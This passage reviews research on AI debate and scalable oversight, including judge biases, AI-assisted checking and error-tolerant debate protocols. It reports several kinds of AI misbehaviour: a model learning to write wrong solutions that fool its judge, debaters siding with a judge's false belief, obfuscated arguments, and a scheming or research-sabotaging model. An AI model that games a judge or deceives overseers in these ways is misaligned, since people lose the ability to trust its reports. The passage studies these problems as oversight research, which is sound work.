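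The styles helped true accusations as well as false ones, so they don't necessarily make verdicts less accurate. The harm depends on who uses them. If the same shift applied to the Covid debates, and only the debater with the wrong answer used the style, accuracy would fall from 70.1 percent to about 61.5 percent, slightly below the judges' accuracy before the debate.

Liu and colleagues first showed the debates to six AI models, and kept a biased version only if it moved at least one model towards the biased side and none away from it. A typical long or jargon-filled speech might therefore have less effect than the ones they kept. But training a debater would also select for whatever works on the judge, so the chosen debates may resemble what a trained debater would produce.

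The more important limit is that nobody answered the rhetoric, because the opponent's speeches stayed the same when the researchers added the style. No debater could say that a long speech contained only one piece of evidence, or that a technical term meant nothing. The experiment shows that these styles influence people when nobody objects to them, but not whether an objection would remove that influence.

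One result suggests that an objection might help. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side used a biased style chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other participants. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, so some people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Only 30 percent identified the side correctly, and 11 percent identified the style.

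Participants were also right 63 percent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty between the two pairs of stories rather than a bias towards the first speaker.

### Debaters with beliefs of their own

A debater may find it harder to argue for something it believes to be false. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this on 145 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four AI models for their views several times and kept only questions on which each model was consistent. The models then debated each other, with another AI as judge, and all four won more often when they argued for what they believed.

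This seems to support the claim that lying is hard. However, the judge usually chose the same answer to a question no matter which debater argued for it. In debates where both sides spoke at once, an average of 84.5 percent of its verdicts on a question agreed. One language model may well share many of another's opinions, and if the judge shared many of the debaters', they would have won more often with their own views because the judge already agreed. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing who believed what, it rated those that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

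Carro and colleagues also described to the models a judge who would probably disagree with them, then let the models choose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge would favor. Irving and colleagues' original rules allow both debaters to give the same answer, so that neither has to lie. But if the judge firmly holds a false belief, both debaters may choose to agree with it, and then neither points out the mistake.

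### Newer experiments with human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar topics, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. About half of the human judges started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each judge read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate but stayed roughly the same after consultancy (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after).

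The rise is statistically significant, but the judges began below 50 percent. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50 percent. With roughly 90 judges, a final score of 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing. A separate group also improved after reading a debate, from 52.0 to 63.0 percent, but this result was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Discussing the debate with one another afterwards did not make that group more accurate.

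AI judges reacted less consistently. Carro and colleagues instructed some of them to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent with a true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent with a false one. With a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 16.7 to 5.6 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. Carro and colleagues told these judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons, so a judge that kept its false belief may have been following instructions.

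Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent accuracy, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, as Irving and Askell's threshold would predict. But Claude Sonnet 4 started at 85.3 percent, about the same as GPT-5.2, and fell to 79.0 percent. That fall was not statistically significant, but the result gives no evidence that a judge as accurate as GPT-5.2 will benefit as much.

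The researchers also had panels of AI judges discuss a debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge who alone was wrong switched to the right answer 17.7 percent of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, lone correct judges gave up the right answer less often (18.7 percent) than lone mistaken judges adopted it (25.8 percent). The experiment cannot separate the effect of different models from that of different personas.

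In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The score weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally, and most of the improvement came from rejecting incorrect ones.

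The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also did much less checking after it received the criticism, and summarised the critic's opinion as evidence. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. The five pairings show that criticism can make a judge less careful, but they cannot show how much the critic's ability and the judge's checking each contributed to success, because the two always occurred together.

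### Training debaters against a biased judge

None of these experiments trained the debaters to win, which would reward any trick that works on the judge.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems through reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell while its rewards rose. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

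This success depended on a word limit. In early attempts, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training would probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. However, a word limit can also keep the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

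When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model learned to fool it sooner, but adding a round of debate in which the solver could answer the critic made up for this. Elasky and colleagues had found that such replies made no difference, but they did not train their debaters. Replies may be more useful against a critic that is learning to make false accusations.

### Which biases an opponent can point out

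An opponent has the best chance when H would recognize the mistake once it's pointed out. For example, if page 40 of the safety report contradicts page 410, the opponent can quote both pages. In the detective experiment, participants who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. This fits the idea that debate works better when judges have something definite to check, though it might also be because the evidence was clearer in some stories.

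H's ten experiments are a harder case. An opponent can name the assumption they share, and H can confirm that it appears in all ten, but H must then change the estimate by the right amount. Suppose H accepts the point and cuts the odds of safety in half, from 1,024 to 1 to 512 to 1. H's estimate of the chance of scheming rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, when it should be 33 percent. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to treat one exposed flaw as enough to lose a debate, but they doubted that this would work for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, because people find these hard to judge. To correct H fully, the opponent would have to explain how to recalculate the odds as well as point out the shared assumption.

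Biases about length, jargon and speaking order affect H without being part of the argument. An opponent can complain that a speech is too long, but H may still find it impressive. Rules deal with these biases more reliably than arguments do. A word limit removes the advantage of length, and showing each debate to different judges in both orders cancels the advantage of speaking first. Whoever writes the rules has to recognise these two biases, but H doesn't. Researchers could test which biases an opponent can correct without such rules by repeating the detective experiment and letting the other side respond to the rhetoric.

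When H makes a value-level error, the opponent can only point out that it conflicts with something else H cares about. If H discounts rare accidents, the opponent might describe the people who would be harmed, or remind H of a similar risk that H refused to take. The résumé experiment depends on this kind of conflict. An employer who believes in treating applicants equally may change their mind on seeing the name given openly as a reason for rejection, but one who thinks the name is a good reason would be more likely to side with the debater who uses it.

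## When AI assistance confirms what the overseer already believes

In a debate, H hears from an opponent who gains by finding a mistake, but most AI assistance has no such opponent. H reads one model's answer, knows that the model is usually right, and looks for evidence about the answer. Most answers have something in their favour, so H finds it and becomes more confident.

Suppose the model is right 75 percent of the time, and H checks its answers by searching for contradictions. On difficult questions, a search might expose only one wrong answer in ten. If H finds nothing, the odds that the answer is right should rise only from 3 to 1 to 3.3 to 1, or 77 percent. But if H assumes that a search would expose eight wrong answers in ten, H will put the odds at 15 to 1, or 94 percent. Someone who knew how weak the search was would occasionally find a contradiction, so their average confidence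 in wrong answers would fall from 75 to 69 percent. H's would rise to 84 percent.

Two biases can produce this result. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. H can adopt a belief because of automation bias and then keep it because of confirmation bias. If H already held the belief, confirmation bias is enough. For example, if H counts the ten related experiments separately, an assistant's summary that lists all ten will reassure H.

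### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 British freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each option. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and gave new probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions.

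Half of the participants also received six research questions, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. For one Lojban translation, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs that distinguished the options. The questions didn't improve accuracy. Participants who received them were right 73 percent of the time, and the others 74 percent.

In both groups, confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the online research, even when the answer was wrong, but participants moved further towards right answers than wrong ones. Participants who had the guidance moved less towards GPT-4's right answers than those who didn't, but just as far towards its wrong ones, so the guidance seems to have made people more doubtful only when GPT-4 was right.

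Many participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. One wrote of a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another looked up each suggested research question to see whether the results agreed with GPT-4, and they did. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those it had marked as high priority, only 55 percent were. GPT-4 wrote both the answer and the guidance, so a misunderstanding could easily affect both.

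In an earlier, longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that the last 39 participants earned $15 for each right answer and still became more confident in wrong ones. They also describe ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer. This group was right 73 percent of the time, about the same as participants with AI help, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study.

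Ten people are too few to show how much of the rising confidence came from seeing GPT-4's answer first. The twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones where an ordinary web search misleads almost anyone.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people question an unreliable chatbot while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story that participants had only five minutes to consult.

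| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with its best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

These results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one unusually good performer from each. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. H would have no such feedback on the safety report.

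Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Participants did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

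Suppose someone knows the answers to 43 percent of the exam questions and guesses among four options on the rest. They would score 57 percent alone. If they instead accepted a model's answers on the questions they didn't know, and the model was right on 57 percent of those, they would score almost 76 percent. That is very close to the real result, and they wouldn't need to be able to tell when the model is wrong.

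The transcripts don't prove that people did this. Harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. On the story questions, the number of messages was not linked to accuracy. Participants often checked the model's answers to these questions by asking it for a quotation and then looking for it in the text.

Deferring works only while people know things that the model doesn't. Once the model also knows the other 43 percent, the person adds nothing. Deferring also corrects bias poorly, because H would keep every mistake that H is confident about and adopt the model's mistakes everywhere else.

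In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer on their own. They gave 192 people four questions each and let them talk to GPT-3.5, which was right on 75 percent of the questions when asked directly. People were right 55 percent of the time before the conversation and 69 percent afterwards, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's direct answer. Others, who first read the model's arguments for both options in a kind of one-round debate, scored 73 percent, which was not significantly different from the model's 75 percent.

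### Where assistance has helped

Google DeepMind's experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* had better results. People judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate, sometimes with help from an AI fact-checker. The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, and the majority verdict of unassisted people was right on 80.6 percent. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, and using their verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3 percent. Accuracy rose further, to 91.3 percent, when those people saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict.

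Legal work provides another favourable case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviewers who checked cases against a list of legal requirements. Reviewers with an AI assistant outperformed both unassisted reviewers and the assistant itself on most requirements. They accepted some of the assistant's mistakes but caught the majority.

Results for critique models, which point out flaws in another model's work, are less clear. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, OpenAI's CriticGPT found flaws better than individual people did, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic can also reject a bad solution for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects flawed solutions with experts' notes on what is wrong. Some of these solutions are computer programs paired with arguments that reach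 the right verdict but misidentify the error. An overseer who relied on such arguments would score well on a test that checks only verdicts, without having learned to find flaws.

Average accuracy can hide a similar problem. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the DeepMind research, Bridgers (2024) explained why accuracy should be measured separately for cases where the assistant is right and cases where it is wrong. If people do worse with help than without it on the cases the assistant gets wrong, they trust the assistant too much, even if their overall accuracy has gone up.

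*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* measured this on 3,957 questions, with 416 people and newer models. In one form of assistance, a model split each task into parts and suggested answers to most of them. The majority verdict of three people was right 62.5 percent of the time without help and 64.5 percent with it. But on questions the model got wrong on its own, the majority's accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. The researchers did not take these comparisons as proof that the assistance caused the fall. If it did, the assistance prevented many of the corrections that people are there to make, despite the small overall gain.

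### Judging before seeing the answer

H could write down a verdict before reading the assistant's. This is an example of "cognitive forcing", a step that makes people think before they accept advice. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such steps reduced over-reliance on AI, although people liked them less than easier designs.

Recchia and colleagues' participants all made their own judgment before seeing the AI's assistance, and they still became more confident in wrong answers. Nobody in the main study skipped that step, so their confidence might have risen even more without it. Most of them also knew little about the subjects, and a person whose first guess is close to 50 percent has little reason to resist a confident answer.

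If an expert overseer, H, wrongly decides that the model is safe before consulting anyone, the assistant can't have caused the mistake, but H now has a verdict to defend. Judging first therefore protects H's independence more than H's accuracy. It is most useful when someone records H's first verdict and compares it with the assistant's, so that they can investigate any disagreement even if H later changes their mind.

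Another way to preserve independence is to have people judge without help, then choose between their verdict and the model's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, always choosing correctly would have raised accuracy from 65.3 percent for the model alone to 78.0 percent. But the selection methods tested, mostly based on how confident each side was, did slightly worse on average than always using whichever source was better overall. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 points over the model from this approach. On tests of deception, the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance.

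### Hiding which answer the model favours

The DeepMind experiments compared nine kinds of assistance on the sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. When its verdict was right, people who saw only its search results and quotations were right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent without help. When its verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0 and 61.5 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Also showing people its reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to about 85 percent when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted people when it was wrong.

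The quotations may have been sound even when the fact-checker drew the wrong conclusion from them. Like Armstrong's ministers, an assistant that selected evidence to support its conclusion could mislead H without stating a verdict. With practice, people's unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. After that, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the full reasoning with a verdict and confidence score made people less accurate.

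Hiding only how the model ranks several answers seems to work less well. In another part of *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people saw up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason, but not the model's ranking. Their accuracy on questions that the model got wrong was 20.6 percent, compared with 36.7 percent without help. When the model's top answer was wrong and a lower-ranked one was correct, people who picked from the list rarely chose the correct one, doing so 11 percent of the time on a lie detection test. The model's reasons may have made its top answer more convincing even without a label.

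Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, so showing the answers in a fixed order can also reveal which one the model prefers.

### Looking for evidence against the answer

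H could instead ask the assistant for the strongest case against its own answer. Recchia and colleagues tested something close to this in a preliminary experiment, in which everyone talked to GPT-3.5 and some people saw arguments for both options. The conversation multiplied the odds people assigned to GPT-3.5's original answer by about five if they did not see the arguments and by about three if they did. People who saw the arguments were also more accurate on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Because the other group also talked to the model, the result doesn't show that two arguments are better than no help.

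DeepMind's one-round debate, which showed the case for each verdict side by side, did not make people trust wrong verdicts more, but it also did not help them when the fact-checker was right. They may have ignored it. Debates with several rounds have sometimes done better, as in the experiment on Covid-19 claims.

A request for contrary evidence also has to address the right question. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide conversations into smaller tasks so that people could help decide whether an AI was behaving deceptively. For a conversation about gardening, the model produced tasks about gardening advice and none about whether the AI was acting suspiciously. The method did not improve results on any of the three deception tests.

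People who do their own checking can make the same mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some than on others. A fuller record of the agent's work may not help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a detailed log, and that displays focused on the agent's steps could encourage them to trust the agent too much.

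"Is there any evidence against release?" is therefore a weak question for H to ask about the safety report. H would do better to ask what results the ten experiments would have given if their shared assumption were false. If the results would have been the same, they shouldn't reassure H.

### More accurate models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, and Recchia and colleagues tested simple procedures. They caution that their results provide little evidence about stronger forms of oversight or about expert judges. Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but this could make the remaining ones harder to catch. Suppose a model is right 97 percent of the time, and H finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the model's answer is wrong as if it is right. The answer is still about 76 percent likely to be right. H could reasonably accept it, and would sometimes accept a mistake after finding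 real evidence against it.

That reasoning works only if the 97 percent applies to the question at hand. Recchia and colleagues worry about an evaluator who has to decide whether a model is telling the truth about its own goals but already trusts it because it is so often right about other things. Hiding the model's answer wouldn't help, because the evaluator can guess it. A scheming model could have an excellent record on law and surgery, so that record should barely affect H's estimate of whether the model is scheming.

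## Debate rules that tolerate a limited share of wrong judgments

Opponents and assistants try to improve H's judgments. Another approach is to accept that H will get some questions wrong and change the rules of debate so that no conclusion can depend on just a few of H's answers.

Debate is meant to reach the answer of a much larger computation, M, without running all of it. In M, every argument is followed to its end and H settles each final point. If every question split into ten and the splitting went six levels deep, H would have a million questions to answer. When H's biases make M's answer unsafe, even a debate that reproduces M's answer perfectly will be unsafe.

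### Letting the critic overrule H

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving assumed that H is wrong on at most a share ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. He hoped developers could deal with known errors in other ways. The share is weighted by μ, the probability that each question comes up.

In his version of debate, an AI system called Alice argues that a statement is true, and another called Bob argues that it is false. Bob chooses a classifier, R, which marks some questions for rejection. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace H's answer with any other. The only limit is

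Pr(R marks x) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ

Suppose Alice's statement is false but H's mistakes make it look true. If the assumption holds, H's mistakes are rare enough for Bob to correct them all. But Bob can also change answers that H got right. Irving concluded that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only when some argument for the statement survives every set of changes within Bob's limit.

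Alice may therefore lose even when her statement is true. If she argues that the model is safe, a wrongful loss delays a product. If she argues that the model is dangerous, H shouldn't take her loss as evidence that it is safe.

### One chain of judgments or several

Suppose Bob may overrule one of H's judgments. Alice argues that the model is not scheming, and her conclusion depends on every judgment in a single chain of ten, such as that the developer ran the tests properly and that the test model resembles the real one. Alice loses if Bob overrules any one of them, even if H judged all ten correctly.

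Now suppose Alice has three separate chains of ten judgments, one based on the model's behaviour, one on its internal activity and one on its training history. Any one chain would be enough to prove her claim. Bob can break only one, so Alice wins.

If the claim is false, each of the three chains must contain a bad step. Bob can correct only one of H's mistakes. Alice therefore loses if H wrongly accepts the only bad step in one chain and rejects the other two chains, but she wins with a false claim if H makes the same kind of mistake in two chains.

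The chains have to be separate. If all three depend on the judgment that the model didn't know it was under test, Bob can break them all by overruling that judgment once. H's ten experiments have this weakness because they share an assumption, and Bob needs only to overrule H's belief in it. This gives Alice a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the assumption. But if M's rule for combining answers treats the experiments as independent, and H is never asked about the assumption, Bob has no answer to overrule.

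### Everyday questions and the questions debaters ask

The main difficulty is choosing μ. Irving distinguished a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters put to H. Developers can learn the induced distribution by observing the debaters, but may not know the natural one. Irving warned that debaters might steer towards odd questions that people rarely face, so a low error rate on everyday questions would not make the debate safe.

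For example, suppose 10 out of every 1,000 everyday questions about AI safety concern very rare harms. H gets 8 of those wrong, along with 2 of the other 990, for an error rate of 1 percent. If the debaters then learn to steer towards rare harms until half the questions that reach H concern them, H will be wrong about 40 percent of the time.

If Bob may overrule H on 1 percent of the questions in the debate, he can correct only about one in forty of H's mistakes. If the limit is instead 1 percent of everyday questions, he can correct all of H's mistakes, but he can also overrule H on every question about rare harms. Those questions make up half of the debate, and Alice could no longer prove anything that depends on them. Developers could test H on the debaters' own questions, but those would keep changing as the debaters trained.

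A single error rate may also be too simple. In a comment on the proposal, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and that manipulation pushes their mistakes in a predictable direction.

### A saved copy of the critic

Bob's classifier needs a verdict on every possible question, and there are too many to list. Irving suggested using an AI system as the classifier. Once the debaters have the main question, the developers save a copy of Bob's current state, which Irving calls Cliff. Before each question goes to H, they ask Cliff whether to reject it, then restore Cliff to the saved state. Cliff keeps no record of earlier questions, so its verdicts can't change in response to Alice's later moves. Alice and Bob, who both act after the save, should be able to predict those verdicts.

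To enforce the limit, the developers draw random questions from μ and count how many Cliff rejects. If the limit is 1 percent, a sample of 10,000 should produce no more than about 100 rejections, while a Cliff that rejected questions at twice the limit would produce about 200. The developers can run this check without human answers, but they must know μ.

Cliff would have to work out in advance which answers could matter anywhere in a huge tree of arguments. Irving thought it might be possible to build Cliff up gradually as the debate goes deeper, but he did not know how. The same question can come up in several branches, so developers can't simply give each branch its own share of Bob's limit.

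He was also unsure what would happen with debaters of limited computing power, who could mark only sets of questions they can describe efficiently. This limit may be less of a problem for biases than for scattered mistakes, because the questions a bias affects may have a short description, such as "questions about rare harms", while a list of unrelated mistakes could be very long.

### Wei Dai's two objections

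Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε, since many important questions have no known answers to compare with H's. Irving suggested that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers from larger teams with more time and expertise, and use those to estimate H's error rate, though they would still need to know μ. He also suggested raising ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lowering it a little, but admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

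The first method finds only the errors that extra time and expertise remove. If the experts also count related experiments separately, they will agree with H, and the estimate of H's error rate will be too low. The second method measures how large ε can be before research stalls, not how often H is wrong. If H is wrong on 3 percent of questions and research stalls when ε reaches 2 percent, developers would choose a value below 2 percent, which gives no guarantee.

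Wei Dai also worried that Bob could overrule exactly the answers that Alice needs. He imagined replacing H with an expert who always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, a question that no general method can answer. The debate is about one program, and μ gives equal weight to every program. Questions about that one program are a tiny share of the total, so Bob can overrule all of them. Even though the expert never makes a mistake, Alice then loses unless she can prove the answer without the expert.

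The same could happen with the safety report, because questions about one model are a tiny share of everything people might ask about AI safety. Wei Dai's argument assumes that Bob chooses the classifier after seeing the main question, as in Irving's procedure with Cliff. Irving's reply addressed only the choice of ε. Measuring Bob's limit on the debate's own questions would block this tactic, but H would then have to be reliable on those questions.

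### Flaws that neither debater can find

Limited computing power creates another problem for real debaters, who may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the wrong step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range but can't say which. Researchers call an argument like Alice's an obfuscated argument.

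In prover-estimator debate, Alice splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. He doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She gains only if she is right about the direction, and the gain depends on the size of Bob's error. In the last round, H's judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

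Suppose Alice and Bob are debating an argument with ten sub-claims, and neither knows which one is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 10 percent chance of being it. Alice can only guess which one it is, so she will probably pick a true sub-claim, where Bob's estimate is off by 10 points. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, Bob's error in that round will be about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

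The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments by giving slightly low probabilities to many sub-claims. To win, Alice needs a stable argument, in which small doubts about the sub-claims cause only limited doubt about the conclusion:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one sub-claim changes

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. A chain of ten judgments has a ρ of 10, because if exactly one link fails, chosen at random, the chain is certain to break even though each link has only a 10 percent chance of failing. Alice's three separate chains are no more stable, because one random failure in each would break all three while each link still has a 10 percent chance of failing. If a conclusion needs the support of only a majority of a large set of studies and two-thirds support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn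 it, so ρ is 4. Extra chains help Alice under Irving's rule, but lowering ρ requires shorter chains or a conclusion that rests on many pieces of evidence at once.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can win with a stable argument whose sub-claims Alice can answer. They also proved that Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low even when the argument is unstable. Each extra sub-claim per round multiplies their bound on Bob's work by more than eight, so the number of sub-claims has to stay small. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

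These proofs treat H's final judgments as correct, though stability limits the effect of occasional errors. If H has a 1 percent chance of error on each final question, and the argument has three levels with a ρ of 4, the chance of a wrong conclusion from M is at most 4 × 4 × 4 × 1, or 64 percent. This guarantee is already weak, and it disappears if H gets even one of those questions wrong every time. The formula uses H's largest chance of error on any question, which would then be 100 percent.

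### Follow-up work in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler procedure for the same kinds of problem. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that the argument is too fragile. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

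In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers do, a single mistake would overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rule, Alice loses for relying on such a narrow majority. If the claim is false and Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support it, at least a quarter of those must be wrong or misdescribed, so a random check has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one.

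Over three levels of argument, Bob's chance of reaching a false statement may fall to 1 in 64, but repeating the debate about 190 times would give him a 95 percent chance of reaching one at least once. Checking every branch would take almost a million final questions. Bob doesn't need to know where the lie is. The guarantee holds for each question separately, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Li and colleagues proved that no procedure can do much better if it can only ask H questions and read the answers.

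But H still has to recognise the lie at the end. If H believes the lie everywhere it could be exposed, Alice can win all 190 debates.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, designed procedures without an opponent, in which one AI system proves its answer to a much weaker checker. One set of procedures requires the answer to stay the same if up to a share ε of H's judgments change. The researchers consider this requirement reasonable because people make mistakes, and an answer that depends on every judgment being right would mean little.

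Here ε is a share of the questions that come up in the computation itself, so Wei Dai's worry about a few crucial questions hidden in a vast collection doesn't apply. But a bias could easily affect more than that share. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could make some tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. Rephrasing could help with a bias that depends on wording, but a majority vote would keep any bias that most of the people share.

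Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made this kind of check more efficient with a technique much like Cliff. The checker restores the AI system to a saved state before each question, so the system can't adapt its answer to the other questions. The researchers warn that the guarantee fails if a dishonest system can store information where the restoration doesn't reach. Cliff would presumably also need to prevent this.

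Guan and colleagues had a simple AI judge, like the one in the first debate experiment, give verdicts on up to 67 million partial views of a handwritten digit. The system then had to prove which way the majority of those verdicts went, and the checker needed only about 76 of them to check the proof. The experiment tested whether the system reported the majority faithfully, not whether the majority was right. It used only images on which the judge's majority was right by a clear margin, and the views were drawn at random, whereas debaters would choose the ones that helped their case.

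### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what a developer would have to show to base one on debate. Its example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, perhaps by faking results. The developer would argue that the system has learned to debate well, that debating well means giving mostly correct answers, that this will remain true while the system is in use, and that the company can tolerate the remaining mistakes.

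The second of those claims depends on M. Because Buhl and colleagues can't compare all of the system's answers with known correct ones, they would show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M and argue separately that M's answers are mostly true. They expect random errors in H's judgments to cancel out during training, but not systematic ones.

A developer could look for systematic errors by holding trial debates in mathematics, where other people know the right answers. But H's accuracy there may not carry over to questions about scheming. On those questions, the developer could check H for known biases, but this would miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues don't know how low the rate of systematic error has to be. They expect that getting good human judgments will be one of the hardest parts of the case, and they suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely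 to be biased. Irving's rule for Bob is one way to do that.

The last claim is about limiting damage. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions before the developers reset it, and at most 1 percent are bad. If successful sabotage takes 50 bad actions, the system will almost certainly take too few to succeed, even if it makes each one as harmful as possible. But if a bias stops H from noticing a whole class of bad actions, the system could take 100 of them, and further training on H's judgments would not reduce that number.

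As an extra check, the developers would hold several debates about each finished research paper and use the paper only if it passed every time. With five debates, a flawed paper would pass about 3 percent of the time if H had an independent 50 percent chance of missing the flaw in each debate, but it would pass every time if H always missed the flaw.

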